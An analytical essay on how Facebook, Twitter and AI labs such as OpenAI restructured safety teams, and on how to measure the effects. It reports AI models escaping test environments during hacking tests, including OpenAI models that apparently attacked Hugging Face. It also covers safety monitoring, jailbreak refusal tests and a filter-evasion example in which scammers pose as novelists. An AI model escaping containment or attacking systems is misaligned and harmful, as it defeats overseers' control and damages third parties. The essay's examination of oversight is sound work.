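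Stamos and two members of his department published some of this work in April 2017 as *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017). His team had wanted to name Russia, but Facebook overruled it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried in Fox Business' *Facebook security chief plans to step down*. The three wrote instead that Facebook could not say definitively who was responsible, but that its data "does not contradict" the conclusion of the US Director of National Intelligence, who had blamed Russia. They linked to his report in a footnote.

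Facebook later defended this wording in its *New York Times Update* (2018), saying it had thought the Director was best placed to identify the source. Stamos partly agreed. He told Frontline that governments should normally make such accusations and that the reference to Russia was obvious to any reader, but also that it had been "a big fight for us to do anything". Facebook disclosed less than its own investigators wanted, but a document on the House Science Committee website describes the paper as the first in-depth acknowledgement of the problem by a large platform.

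The paper also included a reassuring estimate that content from the known operations made up less than 0.1% of the total reach of political and civic content on Facebook between September and December 2016. The company had not yet found the Internet Research Agency's advertisements. Its investigators had turned to the French and German elections, and they went back to 2016 only after members of Congress kept asking about Russian advertising. That summer they found about 3,000 advertisements and 80,000 unpaid posts. Stamos told Frontline that 135 million people had seen the agency's content, though he still put it well below 0.1% of election news. Both figures can be right, because Americans saw an enormous amount of political content that year.

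The delay doesn't prove that anyone was hiding the operation. Stamos has repeatedly denied that Sandberg or anyone else told him not to investigate Russia, including in a March 2018 memo to colleagues that BuzzFeed News published. His complaint was about disclosure. In *Not only Facebook must change*, a column in the Valley News, he wrote that after the election the company followed a public communications strategy of "minimization and denial", although nobody had tried to lie about the findings. According to Fox Business, the policy team usually argued for saying less and the security team for saying more. Sandberg oversaw both teams, so the executive best placed to settle the argument was also responsible for Facebook's relations with governments. The board's audit committee didn't learn of the investigation until September 2017, about six months after it began.

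Stamos said in his memo that he had proposed a reorganisation shortly before Thanksgiving 2017 because he believed organisational problems had hurt the company's election work in 2016. The discussion he started led to a different reorganisation from the one he had proposed, and it broke up his department. In January 2018 Facebook moved most of his staff to Jay Parikh, who ran engineering and infrastructure, and Guy Rosen, an executive responsible for safety and security who also took over community operations. Stamos kept the red team, which tests the company's defences by attacking them.

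The best-known figures for this change come from the New York Times. As summarised in Dark Reading's *Facebook CISO Stamos to Depart from the Social Media Firm* (2018), Stamos's team had shrunk from 120 people to three, and other managers had taken over his daily duties in December. The same article says the team had moved to the product and infrastructure divisions, so the figures don't mean that Facebook had dismissed 117 security staff. Fox Business says only that "the bulk" of the team moved, and dates the move to January, when Stamos says he announced it. The two dates are consistent if executives made the decision in December. Stamos's memo confirms the reorganisation but gives no headcount.

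When its chief security officer left in August 2018, Facebook didn't appoint a new one. A spokesperson said in Axios' *Facebook security chief leaves after a bruising year* (2018) that the company had placed its security engineers, analysts and investigators in product and engineering teams to deal better with new threats.

Although Stamos had lost most of his department to this policy, he told Frontline that the general idea of making product teams responsible for the harm their products cause was "overdue" but "the smart move". He said investigators could close accounts, but a small change to how Facebook chose posts for its users could have far larger effects. He compared the approach with Microsoft's decision in the early 2000s to make each engineer responsible for the security of their own code. But his memo also asked for performance reviews that reward employees for not releasing a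 product when that is the wiser choice. Without that change, the investigators would depend on managers who still had launch targets to meet.

It is hard to say how well the reorganisation worked. On 31 July 2018, Facebook announced that it had found another coordinated political campaign, so the dispersed staff could still find such operations and the company could still publish them. There was no comparable Russian campaign during the midterm elections that November, but Stamos wrote in his column that Russia and other adversaries appeared to have stayed out of those elections. He also said US intelligence agencies had been much more helpful than in 2016. In late 2017, Zuckerberg had promised to hire 10,000 more people to moderate content and monitor misinformation. Any of these could explain a quieter election, even if the new reporting lines did not help.

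Facebook kept dispersing its security staff. ITPro's *Facebook restructures security teams, displacing over 2 dozen employees* describes later cuts to the teams that detected attacks and responded to alerts. Sources told the New York Times that the company had spent two years breaking up its security group. Facebook said it was updating its methods and still investing in security.

In 2022, nearly four years after Stamos left, Meta put one executive back in charge. It made Rosen its first chief information security officer, responsible for both safety and security risks, according to iTnews Asia's *Meta names Guy Rosen as its CISO*. Meta didn't publicly call the earlier arrangement a mistake, but it evidently saw some value in making one person responsible for both.

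### Public policy and the civic integrity team, 2020

Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president of global public policy, ran the organisation that Cunningham's memo criticised for combining content rules with government relations. Public policy staff also reviewed product changes meant to reduce harm.

Horwitz and Seetharaman describe one of these disputes in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020). Staff wanted to reduce the influence of extremely active users, whose heavy sharing gave some divisive posts a much larger audience. Kaplan objected that this could be unfair to some users. The dispute went to Zuckerberg, who approved the change but told staff to cut its strength by 80%. Kaplan could weaken the proposal without a formal veto because he had enough standing to take the argument to Zuckerberg. The result looked like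 a compromise, even though it removed most of what staff had proposed.

Kaplan's objection had some merit. Some very active users run charities or local news pages, and a rule that reduces their audience harms them. But Kaplan was also responsible for keeping politicians content, so his colleagues couldn't tell whether he objected for the sake of these users or the politicians.

In June 2020, the engineering lead for Facebook's civic integrity team, which dealt with elections and political manipulation, proposed separating content policy from public policy. *Joel Kaplan's Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban* quotes a researcher who resigned that August and complained that safeguards with strong evidence behind them had been "prematurely stifled or severely constrained", often for fear of how policy stakeholders would respond. People who resign over a dispute usually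 think they were right about it, so these complaints are better evidence of a lasting disagreement than of how many proposals deserved to go ahead.

In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up its civic integrity team. Heath's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* put the team at roughly 300 people. According to internal memos, they would join teams in a larger organisation called Central Integrity, under Guy Rosen. The rule-writers stayed in the same organisation as public policy, an arrangement the civic integrity team had complained about.

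On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on civic integrity and later gave internal documents to the press and regulators, argued that Facebook had treated the danger as over once the election passed. Vice's *Facebook whistleblower says company chooses profits over safety all the time* similarly says that executives disbanded the civic integrity team because they believed they had done their duty.

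Facebook rejected this account. Monika Bickert, its head of content policy, said in a television interview transcribed by Media Matters that the company "didn't dissolve that team" but had built a bigger one that the team joined. In CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*, the company said more than 40 teams and over 35,000 people worked on safety and security. It also said it had adjusted its emergency election measures as signals from the platform and law enforcement changed, and had kept the ones it needed in place until February.

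Both accounts may be accurate. The employees kept working on related problems, as Bickert said, but the unit with its own leader and priorities no longer existed, as Haugen said. The 35,000 figure doesn't resolve the disagreement, because most of those people had no part in deciding whether to slow down a political movement. An outsider would need to know what the head of civic integrity could do in November that nobody could do in late December. For instance, could that person still take a warning directly to Zuckerberg, or did it have to go through Rosen, who also had to deal with spam and nudity?

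The timing also limits how much the break-up can explain, because the failure began a month before it. The first large "Stop the Steal" group, which spread the false claim that Democrats had stolen the election, formed on Facebook just after the vote. Facebook removed it within days, but others replaced it while the civic integrity team still existed. Facebook's internal review, *Stop the Steal and Patriot Party* (2021), attributed much of the failure to a gap in the rules. Staff had policies for networks of fake accounts, but few for real people who organised to cause harm, so they judged posts and groups one by one and were slow to see the movement as a whole. The break-up may still have weakened the response in the last weeks before the attack.

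Haugen's criticism also combines two decisions that Facebook could have made separately: breaking up the team and relaxing emergency measures. A company that keeps its team but switches off the emergency measures may fare worse than one that does the reverse.

### Twitter after October 2022

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, its trust and safety staff belonged to a department led by Vijaya Gadde, the company's top lawyer. Musk took control on 27 October 2022 and dismissed her the same day. About a week later he laid off around half of the company's employees. Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, resigned shortly afterwards.

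The clearest figures on the trust and safety cuts come from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that can legally require companies to answer questions about online safety. In January 2024, the Commissioner published staff numbers that X Corp., formerly Twitter, had provided for the day of the purchase and for 31 May 2023.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
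| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The 30% overall reduction was uneven. Twitter kept most of the contractors who read reported posts but lost most of the engineers who built and repaired their tools. A company can do this without collapsing immediately because its existing software keeps working for a while. But spammers and harassers change their methods, and the 55 remaining engineers can't update as many detection systems as the previous 279 could.

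X Corp. also told the Commissioner that its responses to reports of hateful conduct had slowed by 20% for public posts and 75% for direct messages. These delays are the closest thing in the public record to a direct effect of the cuts, because the remaining staff reviewed the reports. But the number of reports may also have risen, which would have slowed even a full team.

Two studies found that hate speech on Twitter rose after Elon Musk bought the company. *Antisemitism on Twitter Before and After Elon Musk's Acquisition* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue and CASM Technology, 2023) found that the weekly number of antisemitic posts in English more than doubled. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler, Lerman and colleagues, 2025) covered January 2022 to June 2023. It found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before, and that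 likes on hateful posts doubled. The rise included racist, homophobic and transphobic posts and lasted at least until May 2023.

In November 2022 Musk posted a chart of a different measure, how often users saw hateful posts, and said it had fallen by a third from its level before a spike in October. Hateful posts could have increased while views of them fell if the software showed such posts to fewer people. The doubling of likes is evidence against that explanation, at least for the posts in the researchers' sample. Outsiders couldn't check Musk's figures because only the company had the data on views.

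None of this research isolates the effect of the staff cuts. Hickey and colleagues noted that the increase began just before Musk completed the purchase, when Gadde, Roth and their staff were still in place. They wrote that the increase could not be directly attributed to any company policy. Some users may have posted slurs to test or celebrate a new owner who had promised fewer restrictions.

Twitter's rules and users then also changed. From late November, Twitter restored many accounts that its previous management had suspended. It stopped enforcing its rule against false claims about Covid-19, and it began selling a badge that had once marked verified accounts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found a surge of new accounts posting antisemitic content right after the purchase, while other users left.

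Suppose a sample contained 1,000 hateful posts per week before the purchase and 1,500 per week afterwards. Of the 500 additional posts, restored accounts might have written 150, new users 200 and emboldened existing users 100, with slower removal accounting for the other 50. Slower removal might instead account for 400, and the other three causes for only 100. Researchers who have only the weekly totals can't tell which explanation is right.

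A better test would compare regions where the company cut staff by different amounts but applied the same rules. The eSafety Commissioner reported that trust and safety staff for the Asia-Pacific region fell by 45%, compared with 30% worldwide. If abuse rose more in that region's languages than in others, and the difference appeared after the layoffs rather than at the time of the purchase, staffing would be a more likely cause. Researchers would still have to account for local elections and conflicts, and they would need data that the company began charging high prices for in 2023.

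The case shows how quickly a new owner can remove a team's protection. Gadde had authority because the previous chief executive and board supported her. Their support did not bind Musk, who had bought the whole company and dissolved its board.

### Meta since 2025

Meta loosened its moderation in January 2025, and in the following months it began to automate the reviews that new products had to pass before release. People often discuss these two changes together.

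Kaplan announced the new moderation policy in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), just after becoming Meta's chief global affairs officer. The executive responsible for government relations was thus presenting the new content rules, four and a half years after Facebook staff had asked the company to separate the two jobs. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users. It also removed some restrictions on posts about immigration and gender. Its software would keep searching for the most serious violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but Meta would act on many less serious ones only after somebody reported them.

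Meta also said it would move its trust and safety and content policy teams from California to Texas and other parts of the country, which Zuckerberg said would reduce concern about bias among the staff. He said the new approach meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff", but Meta would also remove fewer innocent people's posts. Kaplan had estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes.

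Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, which contained the first results, showed that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 6 or 7 of every 10,000 views on Facebook to about 9, and bullying and harassment rose from 6 or 7 to 7 or 8. Meta attributed the increase in bullying and harassment to a burst of posts in March, and said that its efforts to make fewer mistakes had contributed to the increase in graphic content.

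These results fit the tradeoff Zuckerberg described, with fewer wrongful removals and somewhat more harmful content. They are less useful for judging the change in the rules, because Meta counts a post as hateful only if it breaks the company's current policy. When Meta permits an insult it used to ban, that insult drops out of the total. So even if the reported rate of hateful content held steady in 2026, users could be seeing more of what the old rules prohibited. To find out, someone would have to judge a sample of recent posts by the rules of December 2024.

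Allyn and Bond (2025) described the other change in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, an NPR report based on internal documents. Human reviewers had previously examined nearly all important product updates for privacy and safety risks, and product teams could not release anything without their approval. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an immediate decision from an AI system, which identifies risks and sets requirements. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements.

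Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new and complicated problems. That could be a sensible use of reviewers' time. If 900 of 1,000 updates only move a button or change a colour, specialists who stop reading those can give far more attention to the other 100. But NPR reported that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

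The questionnaire is the weak point because the product team fills it in. A team that wants to let teenagers share their location might describe the feature as a small change to an existing map. The system would then assess the feature as described, and no specialist would catch the error. Teams could make this mistake honestly, since most engineers have never investigated a stalker. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta had disbanded Krieger's old team in 2022. According to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*, the team had more than 20 members, including ethicists, and had once persuaded Facebook Dating not to offer a filter for race.

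In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that automated checks had reduced the need for manual reviews. The cuts make it hard for Meta to return to human review if the automated checks perform badly. A cautious company would have kept enough reviewers to recheck a random sample of the automated decisions and count how often they disagreed. If they examined 200 of 900 automated approvals and found six that needed serious changes, Meta could expect about 27 such cases among all 900. It could then decide whether the time saved was worth those errors.

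The managers have changed too. Rosen, who took in the security staff in 2018 and the civic integrity staff in 2020, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving. Assaf Keren, a former security executive at PayPal and Qualtrics, replaced him as chief information security officer, according to SecurityWeek's *Assaf Keren Appointed New CISO of Meta*. Meta also named Alex Schultz, who had run marketing and analytics, its first chief data officer. Axios' *Meta names Alex Schultz first-ever chief data officer* (2026) reports that he oversees user research and the reporting of insights to the board. Facebook's directors waited about six months to hear of the Russian investigation in 2017. An assessment of Meta today should therefore consider whether Keren can take a finding to the directors himself, or whether it reaches them through an executive who has long promoted the product.

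### What the cases share, and the cases nobody hears about

In all four cases, someone who could object lost the standing to do so. Stamos lost his department, civic integrity lost its separate leadership, and Gadde lost her job. At Meta, human reviewers lost the power to hold up most product updates. Headcount is a poor measure of this kind of loss. Facebook kept most of Stamos's people and all or most of the civic integrity team, and could truthfully say it was spending more on safety than ever.

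The companies also made these changes while much else was changing. Facebook was dealing with an election scandal in 2018 and had just come through a presidential election in 2020. Twitter had a new owner, and Meta was adjusting to a new US president. Executives reorganise when they are under pressure, and the same pressure changes the rules, the budget and how users behave, so it is risky to credit or blame a reporting line for what happened next.

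Most of what outsiders know comes from people with something to defend, either those who lost arguments inside the company, such as Stamos, Haugen and the researchers who resigned, or spokespeople for the side that won. Stamos is more convincing than most because he often said things that didn't help his case. He accepted as much blame for 2016 as any other executive, and he praised the policy he had lost his department under.

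A larger problem is that failed moves are more likely to become public than successful ones. Suppose 100 companies move their trust and safety teams, and the move goes badly at ten of them. Employees at five of those ten talk to journalists. Of the 90 companies where nothing goes wrong, one publishes an account of the move. An outsider then knows of six reorganisations, five of them failures, and might conclude that moving a team nearly always goes badly, when the true failure rate in this example is 10%.

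Zoom's move of its team from customer support to Compliance is a rare quiet case. Outsiders know about it only because Maxim and her co-authors wrote their guide. People who write such guides are usually proud of what they built, so their accounts have their own bias.

The record also omits failures that never became known. A team that loses its access to data finds less abuse, so the company may look safer to outsiders than it did before. The people the team would have protected don't know that an investigator once looked for cases like theirs. In the example above, five of the ten failures never became known, but the real proportion may be higher.

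A company about to move its team can avoid some of this uncertainty by first measuring, for example, how long a serious finding takes to reach the board, how often another department blocks or weakens a safeguard, and how quickly reviewers answer urgent reports. It should keep measuring these the same way for at least a year after the move. If possible, it should move the staff for one product or region several months before the rest, so that it can compare the two groups. Facebook had enough products and countries to do this in 2018 and in 2020.

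## What happened when AI labs moved these teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work at least once a year since 2023. The teams involved had different jobs, and only some of them dealt with misuse, though the press often describes the changes as one long retreat. Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Risk assessment tests new models for dangerous abilities and forecasts what later ones may do. A company can close an alignment team without making fraud any easier, so it matters whose work each change affected.

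### The end of OpenAI's trust and safety team, 2023

Dave Willner, who ran OpenAI's trust and safety team, stepped down in July 2023. According to The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*, the team's job was to stop the company's models and products built on them from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content. OpenAI spent months looking for a replacement. It appears to have dropped the search in the weeks after Sam Altman returned as chief executive that November, following his brief dismissal by the board.

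According to The Verge's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), three newer teams replaced OpenAI's trust and safety team. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment studied how to align AI systems smarter than people, and Preparedness assessed new models for severe risks.

Superalignment and Preparedness hardly replaced the old team. A user running a romance scam through ChatGPT fell outside Superalignment's work, and would have fallen within Preparedness's only if the scam pointed to a much larger danger. Safety Systems was the most obvious successor, but it built safeguards rather than investigating people. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, later described the company's safety groups during the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. He listed investigations separately from safety systems, preparedness, alignment and the team that writes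 rules for models' behaviour, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*.

This change affected misuse prevention most directly. Without a head of trust and safety, OpenAI had no obvious executive responsible for both the safeguards and the investigations. If a fraudster kept getting past a filter, an investigator could ban the fraudster's accounts but had to ask another team to fix the filter.

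In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to governments. So OpenAI could still catch serious offenders, though nobody outside the company can tell whether it caught more or fewer than Willner's team would have.

### Three teams with other jobs, 2024–2026

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. It moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation and said this was better than keeping them separate, an argument it largely repeated two years later. Holmes wrote in The Information that critics had good reason to be sceptical, partly because the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that OpenAI also set up a board safety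 committee led by Altman. Altman had left the committee by September, when Kolter became its chair.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had been weak for some time before it closed. The company had promised it 20% of its computing power, but The New Yorker reported that the team received only 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. A misuse team can be weakened in a similar way if it keeps its name and manager but its requests for engineers get the lowest priority.

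Individual departures also reduced the research staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and that only about 16 remained by August. He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving together in protest. His count excludes people who investigate abuse.

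OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the team's work went to the company's new chief economist, but Brundage didn't say where all the other staff would go. He said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. That complaint is more relevant to misuse prevention than the team's work was, because abuse investigators also need their employer's permission to publish findings that may embarrass it.

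OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved its employees to other teams. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's seven employees had promoted the company's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This work was neither alignment research in the usual sense nor misuse prevention, although Gizmodo and TNW both described the team as a successor to Superalignment.

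### New managers for safety, spring and summer 2026

In spring 2026 Altman told OpenAI staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. The change could affect misuse prevention, because OpenAI's Security department includes the threat intelligence staff who hunt hackers. The leaders of these teams no longer reported directly to the person who can settle a dispute with a product head, but that person was also the one raising the money.

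OpenAI merged safety and research in July. Zeff, a reporter at Wired, saw a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already a vice president of research and head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese. Chen explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

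Shorter intervals are a good reason to involve safety staff earlier, but a weaker reason to give safety and research the same manager, because a manager who has to release models quickly has less time to hear objections. Glaese's background in alignment makes her a better choice than most research managers, but her successor may not share it.

The merger covered the teams that build safeguards into models, and misuse prevention depends on those safeguards. It did not include the abuse investigators, who Jason Kwon says report to him.

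| Date | Change at OpenAI | Work mainly affected | Effect on misuse prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Three teams replace trust and safety | Misuse prevention | Direct: safeguards and investigations separate |
| May 2024 | Superalignment closes | Alignment research | None visible |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closes | Forecasting and advice | None visible |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment closes | Promotion of the company's mission | None visible |
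| Spring 2026 | Altman gives up oversight of safety and security | Safeguards and security | Possible: less access to the chief executive |
| July 2026 | Safety joins research under Glaese | Safeguards, alignment and risk assessment | Indirect: safeguard builders get a research manager |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness loses its head | Risk assessment | Indirect: its tests help decide which safeguards a model needs |

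### The dispute over Preparedness, August 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for subjects such as biology and hacking. Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended the restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The same article quotes an anonymous source saying that staff worried the company was not focused enough.

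OpenAI denied the report on 18 August, pointing to its research leaders for each subject, who all reported to Jain. Engadget apologized for the original story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed Preparedness. TNW added the denial to its article but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

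In both accounts, Scandinaro gave up the job, separate leaders handle separate subjects, and the work continues. TNW added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether those leaders still form a team and on how much changed in July.

The team's history suggests how both sides could believe their own accounts. OpenAI moved its first head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring. In April 2025 a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. If that was still true in July 2026, OpenAI may have removed only the person who led the work across those teams. It would then be honest both for OpenAI to say that little had changed and for staff who had lost their shared leader to say that the team was gone.

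In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) says the hire would lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging and containing dangerous abilities. Scandinaro came from Anthropic to take the job in February and held it for about five months. OpenAI's denial didn't explain why the company no longer needed someone in that role.

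Some of the coordination may happen elsewhere. In 2025 OpenAI said it had put all the governance of this work under a Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose chair changes every year. Under that April's version of the framework, the group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The document didn't name the members. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Her one-year term should have ended by then, so her departure may not have left the group without a chair. For anyone judging OpenAI, knowing who chairs the group now would be more useful than settling whether "disbanded" is the right word.

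### The case for integration and the case against

The case for integration is that specialists can catch dangers earlier. A hacking specialist who works beside the people training a model may notice that the half-trained model can find security flaws unaided, and ask for tighter isolation the same day. A specialist in a separate department may first see the finished model two weeks before its launch. By then the model has run inside the company for months and is much harder to change. This argument grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the harm came before any release.

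The first of two arguments against this is that nobody may see how separate findings fit together. For example, the hacking specialist might find that a model can write attack software but needs a person to plan the attack, while the self-improvement specialist finds that the same model can plan and run a month-long project alone. Each would report a result below the danger threshold, even though the model may be able to carry out a whole attack by itself.

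The other part concerns the authority to object. At OpenAI, a specialist's objection goes to Jain and then to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. Jain can bring separate findings together by reading all the assessments, but that doesn't make her independent of her manager. A separate Preparedness department wouldn't have solved this problem either if its head had reported to the same executive.

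### How OpenAI handled Astra

The new arrangement was tested about a week after the reported break-up. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, after evaluations over the previous few days raised concerns. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

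OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, the same day as the denial about Preparedness. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and said it would release Astra soon, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

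These events count against the strongest version of the critics' argument. After the merger and the loss of Preparedness's head, somebody at OpenAI could still slow an important model, and the company acted within days of seeing the results. It limited the model's cybersecurity abilities even though, according to Fortune (2026), it regards sales of AI for defending against hackers as a critical source of revenue.

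But the slowdown is weak evidence that integration caused the restraint. OpenAI had defined the Critical level before the reorganisation, so the specialists were applying an existing rule. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack, which had already brought the company bad publicity and questions from Congress, so almost any structure might have produced a pause in those weeks. TNW pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision, so it can't yet be credited to the merged teams.

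The restart doesn't show that research overruled safety either. OpenAI resumed the large run three weeks after the first announcement and set out its release plan four days later. It supported the plan with test results. In one set of tests designed to get around Astra's safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. A more independent team might have accepted this evidence or asked for another month, and we can't know which.

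The older structure had failures too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one team saw warning signs in late May that the leaders of the response in early July didn't know about. So OpenAI had trouble putting separate findings together even while Preparedness still had a head. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, safety experts argued in July that OpenAI might already have crossed its own limits. If they were right, a dedicated team had not ensured a timely warning.

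A new OpenAI procedure may matter more than which team reports to whom. When the company's monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams at the same time. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Safety specialists therefore don't have to persuade researchers to stop, because a researcher who wants to continue has to show that it is safe. OpenAI could handle abuse the same way, for instance by suspending a business customer's access when there is strong evidence of fraud, unless someone can quickly explain the evidence.

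### Changes at other labs

Google made a similar argument for integration two years before OpenAI's merger. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. He moved other responsibility teams into the company's central trust and safety department, which has a different manager. Splitting the teams this way makes sense for misuse prevention, because the people who build a safeguard and the people who judge whether it works don't need the same manager.

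Meta went further towards integration. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group developing generative AI products. They could influence those products sooner, but they now worked for the people who had to ship the products. Meta had already disbanded its responsible innovation team in 2022, and in 2025 it reduced human review of product changes.

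Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020 and helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. A reorganisation in 2022 left around seven, and Microsoft laid them off in early 2023. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. This separated writing the rules from helping engineers follow them, and the second job usually needs more people. The team didn't investigate abusive users, so its closure is poor evidence about misuse prevention at Microsoft.

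Anthropic's public changes have been smaller. In October 2024 it put Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in charge of carrying out its policy on the risks of powerful models. This gave one person senior roles in both science and safety. Critics later objected to a similar overlap at OpenAI, but Anthropic's attracted much less attention. In March 2026 Anthropic grouped its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, with its researchers who study the economy and society in a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, another co-founder. Neither change moved the Safeguards department.

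The case at xAI, Musk's AI company, is the most closely connected to misuse, although staff left the safety team and it was not formally reorganised. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. CNN reported that the safety team, already small, had lost several members in the weeks before, and that Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok. His objections could have caused both the departures and the weak safeguards, so a fully staffed team under the same owner might not have prevented the abuse.

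Labs with different structures had similar failures, which also makes it harder to blame any one structure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had all disclosed cases in which models left their test environments during hacking tests. The incidents differed in severity, and a bad structure could still have made one lab slower to react. But they probably all happened because models had become better at hacking than their developers expected.

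### Evidence that a reorganisation changed outcomes

If Chen is right, integration should lead to faster action, which a lab can measure. For each serious danger, the lab would record when an employee first noticed the problem, when someone with the authority to stop the work heard about it, and when that person made a decision. If the typical time between the first and last of these fell from 20 days to four after a merger and stayed there for a year, integration would deserve some credit. The Astra case provides only one fast decision, made while the whole company was on alert.

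The critics expect fewer or weaker objections, which are harder to interpret. Suppose specialists objected to eight of 20 launches in the year before a merger, and managers delayed five of those. The next year, the specialists objected to two of 20, and managers delayed both. The managers would look more responsive, but objections could have fallen either because the models had become safer or because the specialists had become less willing to object. Outside testers could investigate this by examining the launches that nobody opposed. If they found serious problems in one of the 12 unopposed launches before the merger and in six of the 18 afterwards, the specialists had probably become too reluctant to object.

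As with Meta's figures on hateful posts, a change of definition could make the comparison unreliable. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. If the next few models get lower ratings, that could be because they are safer, because the new managers are more lenient, or because the definitions have changed. Rating every model under both the old and new versions of the framework for a year would at least rule out the last explanation.

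These measures would reveal little about ordinary fraud or harassment. For misuse prevention, a lab should track how long a criminal's method keeps working after an investigator reports it. Suppose an investigator reports that scammers can get past a filter by pretending to write a novel. If engineers took 30 days to fix such problems before joining the research department and nine days afterwards, the merger has helped the scammers' potential victims. It has hurt them if fixes take longer because engineers put more interesting research first.

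The lab should also track how many of these requests engineers refuse or never answer, since a fast average response time can hide requests that nobody acted on. Internal audit should do the counting, not the executive who ordered the merger.

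## Counting harms when the count embarrasses the company

A company that measures abuse of its own service also decides how hard to look for it. If it reports fewer scams this year than last, there may have been fewer scams. Its staff may also have found a smaller share of them, or stopped classing some of them as scams. A simple formula separates these possibilities:

reported cases = true cases × share detected × share classed as harm

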